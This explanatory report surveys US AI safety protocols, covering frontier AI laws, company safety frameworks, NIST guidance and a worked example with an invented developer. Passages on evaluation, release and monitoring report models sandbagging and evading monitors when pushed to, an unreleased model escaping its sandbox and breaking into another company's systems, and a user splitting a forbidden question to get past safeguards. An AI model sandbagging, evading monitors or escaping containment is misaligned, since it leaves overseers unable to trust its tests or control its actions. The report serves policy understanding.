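# Safety protocols for AI systems in the United States: what they contain and how they could become national law

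## What is a safety protocol for an AI system, and who sets one in the United States?

A safety protocol for an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the set of steps that the people who build or use the system follow to assess, reduce, monitor and report the harm it could do. These steps can be technical, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before its release, or organizational, such as deciding which executive can halt that release. Federal law, in title 15 of the United States Code, defines AI broadly as any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by humans. The definition covers both chatbots and programs that rank job applicants.

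In the United States, the companies that build the most capable AI models write their own safety protocols. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest of these companies to publish their protocols. The federal government offers advice, and it tests models when their developers agree. Federal rules apply to AI in some sectors, such as medicine, but as of early December 2026 Congress has not passed a general AI safety law.

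### Frameworks, reports, standards, guidance and statutes

Five kinds of document bear on a safety protocol, and they differ in who writes them and how binding they are. Checking whether a new model would help an untrained person make a biological weapon illustrates the differences. Under the protocol itself, the company's staff test the model for that ability and compare the results with a threshold the company set beforehand. If the results exceed the threshold, they add safeguards or hold the model back.

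A safety framework is the document in which the company sets out this procedure for all its advanced models. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes frameworks as documents on how a company evaluates and addresses catastrophic risks, which in US frontier AI laws means risks of mass casualties or about $1 billion in damage. California's statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, uses the name "frontier AI framework" and defines it as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". *The FRONTIER Act*, a 2026 House bill from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, uses the same definition. A framework may still not match what the company does in practice. Bullock's example is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which meets California's requirement with a framework that describes its practices in cursory terms. An outsider cannot tell from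 such a document whether the company does little to manage these risks or does more than it describes.

A transparency report, also called a "model card" or "system card", covers a single model. In the weapons example, a reader would look there for the new model's test results. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the state laws with the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. The draft would require a developer to publish the report on or before the day it deploys the model. The report would include the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses, as well as risk assessments and outside parties' role in them.

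A technical standard sets a common method so that a third party can compare results from two laboratories testing for the same ability. Committees of experts and industry representatives usually write standards, and companies follow them by choice unless a law or contract requires it. A regulator sets safety standards for cars, but AI models have no equivalent. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report by Garance Burke, describes how the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration runs cars with dummies inside into walls, publishes the data and prescribes national safety standards.

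Agency guidance is advice that a government body issues under its own name. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal government's measurement institute, is taking public comments until February 22, 2027, on a draft about how to evaluate "uplift", meaning how much more a person can do with an AI system's help than without it. A company breaks no rule by ignoring the draft, whether it tests for weapons uplift in some other way or not at all.

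A statute is a law that a legislature passes, and it carries penalties. California's allows up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. A statute can also make a framework compulsory, or authorize an agency to turn its advice into rules. Bullock considers that second possibility very important because the draft federal act would let the Commerce Department set a minimum quality for frameworks and model cards, which would close the gap seen in xAI's document.

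### Frontier models and the compute threshold

The statutes and bills on catastrophic risk apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. The law defines a frontier model as a foundation model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. California's statute defines a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan specifies that the FRONTIER Act's count of operations includes the original training run and any substantial modification afterwards.

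An operation here is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. One chip performing 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach 10^26, and ten thousand of them would take just under four months. Engineers often estimate the total operations used to train a large language model as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of adjustable numbers in the model and D is the number of tokens (text fragments) in its training data. By this estimate, training a model with one trillion adjustable numbers reaches 10^26 operations at roughly 17 trillion tokens.

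Training sets those adjustable numbers, called weights, which determine what the model produces. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on other machines, where the developer can't monitor it or limit access. Theft of weights is therefore a standard example of a critical safety incident, which developers must report by law. Some developers give their weights away, as the Chinese company Z.ai did with GLM-5.2 in June 2026. Safeguards that depend on the developer's own servers don't protect downloaded copies.

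Lawmakers use training compute as a proxy for danger because a developer can calculate it before anyone knows what the finished model can do. Larger training runs have also tended to produce more capable models, and they cost so much that a compute threshold exempts nearly every small company. An analysis by the California Assembly described the state's bill as aimed at the developers of "the most powerful and expensive models", with annual revenues above $500 million. But training compute is an imperfect measure of ability, because better algorithms, better data or more computing when the model is used can give a model below the threshold the abilities that worried lawmakers in models above it. A fixed threshold also covers more models over time, whether or not they are dangerous, because each generation of chips makes 10^26 operations cheaper.

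Under the draft Great American AI Act, the director of the federal testing center would recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2028, whether to update the key definitions. California's law has a similar provision. The draft would also exclude developers with gross revenue of $50 million or less, whereas the state laws use revenue only to identify "large" frontier developers, which have heavier duties.

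In these texts, a developer is the company that trains a model or starts to train it. A deployer uses the model in a product, service or agency, as a bank does when it runs its customer chatbot on another company's model. In California's statute, however, to "deploy" a frontier model means to make it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, which the developer itself does when it releases the model. Giving the model to an outside tester does not count as deploying it.

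### Who holds which powers

NIST is part of the Commerce Department. Its best-known document on the subject is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023. Bullock calls the institute "nonregulatory", which means it can neither order a company to run a test nor fine one that refuses.

The same limit applies to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the body inside NIST that tests advanced models. Its official name changed in the autumn of 2026, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its current tasks. The center develops guidelines, signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security, chiefly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models. The list includes no power to compel, and the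 center tests models before release by agreement with their developers. Microsoft, xAI and Google DeepMind have signed such agreements, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

The Associated Press (AP) put the center's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. The center has had no permanent leader since its last director resigned after a few months in 2026, and two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to one of its offices. The AP also reported on November 8 that the center had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress had begun asking in August why its reports on the safety of particular systems no longer appeared. However, NIST's list of publications includes at least two guidance documents under the center's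 new name, the uplift draft and a set of practices for responding to incidents during training and evaluation, though such guidance does not replace test results on named American models.

The Commerce Department, which oversees both bodies, has stronger powers, though Congress created them for other purposes. In June 2026 it used its control over exports to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to the company's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public. To set standing safety rules, the department would need a statute granting it rulemaking power, the authority to write detailed, binding rules after giving the public notice and a chance to comment.

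Only Congress can grant that power. It also controls the center's funding and can override state laws. The White House can act faster than Congress, but its reach is more limited. An executive order directs federal agencies, and it applies to private companies only where an existing statute gives the president authority over them. The next president can revoke it. Presidents can also ask companies for promises. States can pass binding laws, and three have done so for frontier models. The companies decide what tests to run and what results would stop a release, and their protocols are the only ones that operate from day to day, even when others require or review them.

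### From the 2023 commitments to December 2026

Federal policy began with voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made to President Joe Biden's White House in July 2023 on the "safe, secure, and transparent development" of their models. In October 2023, Executive Order 14110 set the 10^26 threshold above which developers had to report training runs and safety test results to the government. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute. According to EA Crux Project's *US AISI*, an online timeline, the government announced the US AI Safety Institute, the first version of the center, as part of the same order, and the institute signed agreements for access to models with Anthropic and OpenAI on August 29, 2024. The institute and its British counterpart then tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

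President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the reporting duty, the only duty on developers. A new order of January 23, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, gave White House officials 180 days to write an AI action plan. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The center's tasks in that statement were still testing, guidelines and voluntary agreements, and its current page repeats them almost word for word.

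Congress came closer to limiting state laws than to passing its own. In the summer of 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike a proposed ten-year pause on state AI regulation from a budget bill. California enacted its frontier law that autumn, and New York and Illinois followed.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities, and the administration's tone changed. Executive Order 14409 of June 2, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), led to a voluntary program for testing models before release. The White House completed the program's framework in August but had still not made it public when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September. That month Trump also asked companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact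 with no announced way to check compliance, so federal policy again relied on companies' promises, as it had with the Biden commitments three years earlier.

A further order, announced on September 29 in *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), directed agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". This explains the center's new name and the odd wording of recent federal documents. The order does not change what the law covers. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported that it defines the new term using the existing statutory definition of AI.

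Legislation has moved slowly. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). One of them would require developers of advanced AI to be transparent, report incidents and undergo outside audits. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on September 29 that it was unclear whether Senate negotiators could even introduce a bill before the November election. The situation had not changed by the first week of December, when Senator Bernie Sanders declared AI a "national emergency" and called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

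### Risks from frontier models and from ordinary systems

Most AI systems in use are nowhere near the frontier, and they cause a different kind of harm. A hiring program may reject qualified applicants, or a companion chatbot may encourage a distressed teenager. Each case is much smaller than a catastrophe, but there can be many of them. The harm also depends heavily on the setting. The same language model may be harmless when it drafts emails but do damage when it advises patients. Responsibility for the protocol therefore falls largely to the deployer, who knows the setting. The protocol includes measuring errors among the people the system affects, giving them a way to reach a human, and monitoring complaints after launch.

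The concern with a frontier model is an ability that could cause a disaster in almost anyone's hands or through the model's own actions. The developer has to look for such abilities before release and protect the model's weights, because a deployer can do little about either. The developer must also use tests that only approximate a catastrophe to judge the risk of one that has not happened, whereas a bank can count its chatbot's mistakes from its own records.

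State laws reflect this split. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* contrasts California's focus on developing frontier models with the Colorado AI Act, which addressed "high-risk" systems and their downstream use. ZwillGen (2025) found other states turning to companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions. The categories sometimes overlap, since many consumer products run on frontier models. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of a chatbot law that protects users by requiring a company to change how it trains or tests the underlying model before release.

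## What would a developer's safety protocol contain, step by step?

A developer's safety protocol covers a model from the planning of its training to its daily use by customers. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of such company policies in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies that had published one before the revisions of 2026. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), 3.4, took effect on July 8, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April 17. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company wants to manage the gravest risks, while its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how it meets its legal duties in California and the European Union.

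A complete protocol has ten parts, listed here in the order in which a model meets them.

| Part | Record it leaves | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the harms | A list of harms, with an account of who could cause each one and how | A general promise to avoid serious harm | Harms defined by size and cause, with reasons for what the list omits |
| Set capability thresholds | Written thresholds, dated before testing | Wording that no test result could contradict | A stated ability, type of user and baseline, tied to a response |
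| Evaluate the model | Test reports with methods and scores | One test just before release, on a model that refuses dangerous questions | Tests from training onward, on a version that rarely refuses, with outside checks |
| Apply safeguards | A report on each safeguard and its failures | A list of safeguards | A measured failure rate and a limit chosen in advance |
| Secure the weights | Access logs and audit reports | A reference to industry practice | A statement of which attackers the defenses should stop, and trial break-ins |
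| Decide on internal use and release | A signed decision with reasons and objections | A product manager decides at launch | A named person or body can stop the model, even before staff use it |
| Monitor after release | Alerts, reviews and account bans | Staff wait for complaints | Automatic checks, with a deadline for people to respond |
| Handle incidents | An incident log and reports to authorities | Staff improvise | A rehearsed plan, a search for the cause and a new test |
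| Assign responsibility | A list of duties and of staff complaints | Everyone is responsible for safety | A named officer, and a way to complain that bypasses that officer |
| Review and update | A change log | The company edits the text silently | Published reasons for every change, including those that loosen a commitment |

To see how the parts connect, suppose that an invented company, Tern Labs, is training a model called Tern 5.

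### Harms and thresholds

Tern Labs first has to decide how large a harm must be before the protocol applies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets the threshold at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework sets a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Anthropic gives no number. It uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, with existential threats as one example, and deals with legal definitions in separate documents.

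The companies also cover different risks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. To qualify, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025 because it did not fit these criteria. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would instead restrict political uses in its terms of service and watch for violations. The Frontier Governance Framework covers persuasion again, as "harmful manipulation," but without the capability tiers that OpenAI defines for other risks.

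Anthropic has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI (systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend) in sensitive positions, and one for automated research. None covers cyberattacks, the risk that has led OpenAI to adopt its strictest measures so far. Google DeepMind merged its misalignment and automated-research categories in April, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a Substack analysis.

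A capability threshold then describes an ability in words. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level in biology if it gives a novice with basic relevant training meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can do all the engineering or synthesis work without a person. High requires safeguards before release, and Critical requires them during development too. The fixed baseline is important because, if a developer compared each model only with the one before it, small gains could add up to a large danger without ever crossing a threshold.

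Thresholds for automated research have been harder to write. A model crosses Anthropic's threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it performs as a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and that pace lasts for several months. Anthropic reworded its threshold in April and again in July. Under the July text, steady progress does not cross the threshold, even if Anthropic estimates that progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. The company therefore doesn't have to make that difficult estimate, but the threshold is also harder to reach.

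Tern Labs writes that Tern 5 will cross the company's biology threshold if it significantly helps people with an undergraduate biology degree to make a known pathogen. Nobody can test that directly, so the staff instead use 200 questions about fixing failed laboratory procedures, with 70% correct as the warning line. They record the questions and the warning line before they test the model.

### Evaluation during training and before release

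OpenAI runs two kinds of evaluation. Automated tests with a warning line, like Tern's, are easy enough to repeat for every model. If the results show that more evidence is needed, OpenAI runs "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or experts' attempts to get dangerous help from the model. It puts the results in a Capabilities Report for its Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel.

A test is useful only if it gets nearly as much out of the model as a determined attacker could. OpenAI therefore tests a version that almost never refuses, with the best available tools, and treats the score as a lower bound. In a 2024 review that remains on its website, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its evaluations had fallen short of this standard by leaving out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. It had also finished one round three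 days after its three-month deadline. Anthropic extended the interval to six months, arguing that short deadlines led to rushed tests. Under its current policy, it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on the evidence, safeguards and overall risk for all its publicly deployed models.

Partway through training, Tern 5 answers 132 of the 200 questions correctly, or 66%. That is below the 70% threshold, but with 200 questions the margin of error is almost 7 percentage points, so the model's true level could be above 70%. Tern Labs therefore treats the threshold as crossed and starts building safeguards. OpenAI has followed the same rule when it could not rule out that a model had reached a new threshold.

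The finished model scores 76%. Tern's staff then run a trial with 60 biology graduates, who plan a harmless procedure that poses the same technical problems as the dangerous one. Of the 30 who use a version of Tern 5 that doesn't refuse requests, 18 succeed, compared with 6 of the 30 who have only the internet. The difference is 40 points, with a margin of error of about 23. Even the low end, about 17 points, is a large effect, and the staff report that Tern 5 has crossed the threshold.

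A real case from 2026 followed a similar course. OpenAI announced on August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model then in development. It confirmed them on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led trials, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

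Low scores can also mislead, because a model might deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. In its framework, OpenAI plans to use test methods that overcome sandbagging or else assume a cautious upper limit on the model's ability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform without detection in tests where OpenAI pushed it to evade its monitors. OpenAI's alignment tests suggest that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to break safety rules, but a developer can no longer assume that a reassuring score from such a model is accurate.

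### Safeguards and the security of model weights

OpenAI starts by identifying the claim a safeguard is meant to support. A developer might claim that users cannot get dangerous help from the model, that monitors will catch people misusing it before they do much damage, or that only trustworthy people have access. Each claim needs its own measurement. For the first, OpenAI suggests measuring how much effort testers need to find a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the model's refusals.

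Anthropic combines several safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. Separate AI programs called classifiers screen requests and answers. Vetted users can get exemptions, and Anthropic pays outsiders who find jailbreaks. Developers use several layers because each one sometimes fails. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That still left the outer layers to stop about one request in twelve.

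Tern Labs decides that no more than 0.5% of dangerous requests may get through both its layers of protection, the model and a classifier. Its testers write 2,000 dangerous requests, many of them disguised, and the model alone answers 160. The classifier blocked 95% of dangerous answers in earlier tests, so the staff expect 8 to get through, or 0.4%. That estimate assumes that the two layers fail independently, but the disguises that fool the model often fool the classifier too. When the staff test both layers together, 64 answers get through, or 3.2%, more than six times the limit. They retrain the classifier and test again with new disguises, and 7 of 2,000 get through, or 0.35%.

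OpenAI's framework contains no such number. It requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique in an online forum, argued that the framework is a weak commitment because its sections on safeguards generally state no level of assurance. A fixed limit like Tern's is somewhat arbitrary and depends on how inventive the testers are, but an auditor can check whether the company met it.

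None of these layers helps if someone steals the weights and runs the model elsewhere. OpenAI encrypts unreleased weights, requires several people to approve access to them, and logs that access. In 2024, Anthropic published a plan to grant access only temporarily and for a stated reason, and to plant fake weights that would reveal an intruder.

The companies differ on which thieves they plan to stop. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers covered by its ASL-3 security standard, which it had designed for models that could help make known weapons. It argued that few employees could steal the weights and that a jailbreak available to many users was the more likely danger. Google DeepMind tightened its standard in April 2026. According to the Substack analysis, Google DeepMind started from level 2 of a security scale by the research organization RAND and added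 measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Anthropic recommends that the whole industry reach roughly RAND's level 4 for models that could help create new weapons, but it promises only protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for its own.

Tern Labs cuts the number of employees who can access the weights from 140 to 12 and requires two approvals each time they do. It then hires outside specialists to try to steal the weights. The specialists fail, and their report goes into the file for the release decision.

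### Internal use, release and pauses

Employees usually work with a model before customers do, and they often give it access to code and internal systems. A misaligned model could therefore cause harm before its release. For Astra, OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before internal use. Anthropic publishes an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models it has already analyzed. This analysis can appear after employees have started using the model.

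At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report and make the final decisions on deployment. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. Both bodies must approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that other companies' models already pose much of the danger. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a delegate makes the decision. The executive can act without the group, and the board can reverse the decision. At Google DeepMind, a Launch Review forum approves model releases, according to Google (2026). The Substack analysis found the governance section of Google DeepMind's framework thin and its outside accountability limited.

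The frameworks differ most on when a company must pause. OpenAI's has the clearest rule. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard.

That rule was tested in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Astra was not involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release. The company held back its largest planned run until August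 28, then released Astra on September 3.

OpenAI thus accepted costly delays that no federal law required. But the halt was partial, because OpenAI continued smaller-scale work on Astra under stricter controls. In its framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level. When it released Astra, it had promised a revision but had described the new safeguards in blog posts and a system card. Within four weeks of the first warning, OpenAI had written the standard for its own model and judged that the model met it.

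Anthropic has moved away from a firm rule. Its 2024 policy included a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, a model that crossed certain thresholds still needed the ASL-3 safeguards before deployment. The February 2026 rewrite replaced this with two commitments to delay, and both apply only to models past the automated-research threshold:

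- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own safeguards are as good.

If even one such competitor is careless, neither commitment may apply. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, so it could still decide not to pause.

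Anthropic's defense is that if a careful company stops alone, the least careful one will set the pace, and the careful company will lose its ability to do safety research on advanced models. But every developer can make the same argument about the others. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, and outsiders will usually know even less.

OpenAI has a similar exception, which lets it lower its safeguards if a rival releases a model with comparable dangers and weaker protection. It must first confirm this rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Fortune noted that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk. The policy now differs partly in how it measures risk, because OpenAI rates a model's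 ability and its safeguards separately, but the exception for rivals still weakens the promise.

Tern Labs has a stricter rule than any of these. Its safety officer can block a release, and only a board vote can overturn that decision. The officer refuses to sign after the test in which 64 answers got through, and the launch slips by three weeks. After the second test, the officer approves a public release with the classifier on and allows biologists at 40 vetted institutions to use the model without it. The chief executive also signs.

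### Monitoring and incidents

Once customers have a model, they will try things that testers did not. OpenAI first built its most detailed monitoring for internal training runs. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful AI models for investigation. The system should issue an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity if they cannot confirm a false alarm within another 30 minutes. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

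OpenAI applied a similar system to customers' use of Astra with tools. When the system flags an action, a ChatGPT user may have to review it before the task continues, while a task run through the company's programming interface stops. The monitors rely partly on the reasoning that the model writes out as it works. Astra controls that text better than its predecessor did, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage.

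In its first week, Tern Labs also finds that almost all of its monitor's alarms are false, because dangerous conversations are rare. Customers hold 10 million conversations a day, and perhaps 20 involve a serious attempt to make a weapon. The monitor catches 19 of those, but it also flags one in every thousand harmless conversations, or about 10,000 a day, so only about one alarm in 500 is real. Tern adds a slower, more accurate AI reviewer to check the flagged conversations. It passes on about 100 a day, few enough for people to read.

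An incident plan sets out what the developer does when one of those cases is serious. Under the plan in its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI rates the severity of an event, contains it, looks for the cause and then checks whether the law requires a report. An incident record is most useful when it changes later tests. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test with decoy targets to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach the decoys in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, lists incident response and disclosure alongside safeguards for research, internal use and release.

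Six weeks after Tern 5's release, a reviewer finds a user who has split one forbidden question into thirty harmless-looking ones. Tern suspends the account that day and finds four others using the same trick. It retrains the classifier and adds the trick to its set of 2,000 test requests. Its lawyers decide whether the case counts as a critical safety incident.

### Responsibility and revision

A protocol also needs someone inside the company to enforce it, and a way for staff to report that person. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer oversees its policy. Staff can report violations anonymously to the officer or to someone else, and a report about the officer can go to a member of the board. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the company's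 Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms, which limits the group's independence.

Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, some of which tightened it. In April, it let the Long-Term Benefit Trust demand an external review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. The July version left fewer employees able to notice if the public report omits something important. All staff with regular clearance used to see the complete report, but Anthropic now promises to show it to at least 200 employees and gives the rest a version with minimal redactions. It explained that some information is too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

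Frequent revision lets a company learn from its mistakes, but also drop a promise just as it becomes hard to keep. Readers can tell the difference only if the company keeps old versions available and explains each change. Anthropic publishes its old versions and explanations of its changes, and Google DeepMind lists four versions of its framework since May 2024. OpenAI has committed to publishing material changes to its Frontier Governance Framework, with reasons, within 30 days.

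Tern Labs has to revise its protocol a year later, when Tern 6 answers 97% of the biology questions correctly. The test can no longer distinguish a capable model from a far more capable one. The staff write harder questions and publish the reason for the change. They also run the new test on Tern 5 so readers can compare the two models.

### Safety cases instead of checklists

Most of these steps could become items on an auditor's checklist, but a safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, notes that other safety-critical industries use such arguments, and says that AI will struggle to match the standard of rigor set by aviation and nuclear power.

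Tern's safety case would begin with the main claim that releasing Tern 5 with its current safeguards will not significantly raise the chance that a biology graduate causes mass deaths. Three further claims support it: users can't get the dangerous help, thieves can't take the weights, and the vetted biologists will not misuse their access. Under each claim, the staff list their evidence and the assumptions behind it. For the claim about users, these include the 7 failures in 2,000 and the assumption that real attackers are no more inventive than Tern's testers. The user who split up the question proved that assumption wrong. The staff can see at once from the safety case which claim this weakens, whereas a checklist would still show "test the classifier" as done.

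In its 2026 policy, Anthropic switched from listing the controls that each level of danger would require to asking what argument a developer should be able to make. It had found such lists too rigid for abilities that do not exist yet. Google DeepMind requires an internal body to approve a safety case before the company broadly releases a model, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' policies. OpenAI wants to go further and require structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, although it still describes full safety cases as an aspiration.

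This flexibility makes safety cases harder to review. A regulator can check in an afternoon whether a company encrypts its weights, but judging an argument takes expertise and time, and two competent reviewers may disagree. The people who write the case usually want the release to go ahead, so they may not search as hard for evidence against it. Anthropic acknowledges that companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and concludes that third parties should decide which arguments are adequate. It also warns that AI systems may soon do much of the research behind a safety case. Reviewers would then have to consider whether the model under review had manipulated the evidence.

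## How does NIST guidance address these practices?

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) applies to any AI system, from a bank's chatbot to a frontier model. Since 2024, NIST has added narrower documents on misuse, testing, security and incidents, which match the steps Tern Labs followed much more closely. Several are still drafts, and all of them are voluntary. NIST has used "SI" instead of "AI" in titles since September 2026.

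### The AI Risk Management Framework

Congress called for a voluntary framework in a 2020 law, and NIST released it on January 26, 2023. More than 240 organizations from industry, universities, civil society and government contributed over 18 months, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*. The main part is a list of outcomes, meaning statements of what should be true in an organization that handles AI risk well. In NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) there are 72 of these outcomes, or subcategories, in 19 categories and four functions:

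- Govern (19 subcategories) concerns the organization as a whole: its policies, training, suppliers and lines of responsibility, and how it retires old systems.
- Map (18) concerns the setting of one system: its purpose, users, legal duties, limits, and likely benefits and harms.
- Measure (22) concerns testing before release and tracking afterwards.
- Manage (13) concerns decisions: whether to go ahead, which risks to deal with first, and what to do when something goes wrong.

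The Govern function applies across the other three, which are Map, Measure and Manage. NIST expects most users to move from Govern to Map. But it writes that the actions "do not constitute a checklist", and organizations may perform the functions in any order and choose only the subcategories they want.

Much of the Measure function deals with the traits of a trustworthy system, which subcategories 2.5 to 2.11 cover in turn: validity and reliability, safety, security and resilience, accountability and transparency, explainability, privacy, and fairness. These traits can conflict. For example, a company that logs every conversation to make its chatbot accountable also collects more private data. NIST does not rank the traits, but it expects managers to have a record of measurements on which to base their decisions when these traits conflict.

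Suppose a bank wants to build a customer chatbot on Tern 5. To use the framework, its staff choose the subcategories that apply, assign each one to somebody and keep evidence that the bank has achieved it. NIST's online Playbook lists suggested actions for each subcategory. The bank doesn't need NIST's approval or have to send it the results. Under the Map function, the staff write down what the chatbot is for, who will use it and what could go wrong. They should then know enough to decide early whether to build it.

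Subcategory Map 1.5 of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework reads, "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." A signed memo from a bank's managers would satisfy it if the memo stated, with reasons, that the bank's chatbot may misstate a fee in at most 0.5% of answers. Measure 2.6 calls for a system to be "demonstrated to be safe", with its remaining risk inside that tolerance, and to be able to "fail safely". Suppose the bank asks 2,000 test questions about fees and gets 3 wrong answers, or 0.15%. Allowing for chance, the true rate could be as high as about 0.44%, still within the limit. To check that the chatbot fails safely, staff ask for things outside its scope, such as tax advice, and record how often it hands the customer to a person. Manage 2.4 covers the ability to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system that misbehaves. The bank could document this with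 the name of the employee who can switch the chatbot off and the log of a drill.

A less careful bank could set its tolerance at 5%, run the same test and get 80 wrong answers, or 4%. Its paperwork for Map 1.5 and Measure 2.6 would be just as good, but its customers would be given a wrong fee about 27 times as often. An outsider who knows only that a company "follows the AI RMF" therefore knows something about its procedures but very little about its level of risk.

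The subcategories apply to Tern Labs, a frontier developer, as much as to the bank, but none of them mentions capability thresholds, model weights or models that underperform on purpose. NIST wrote them before METR proposed frontier safety policies.

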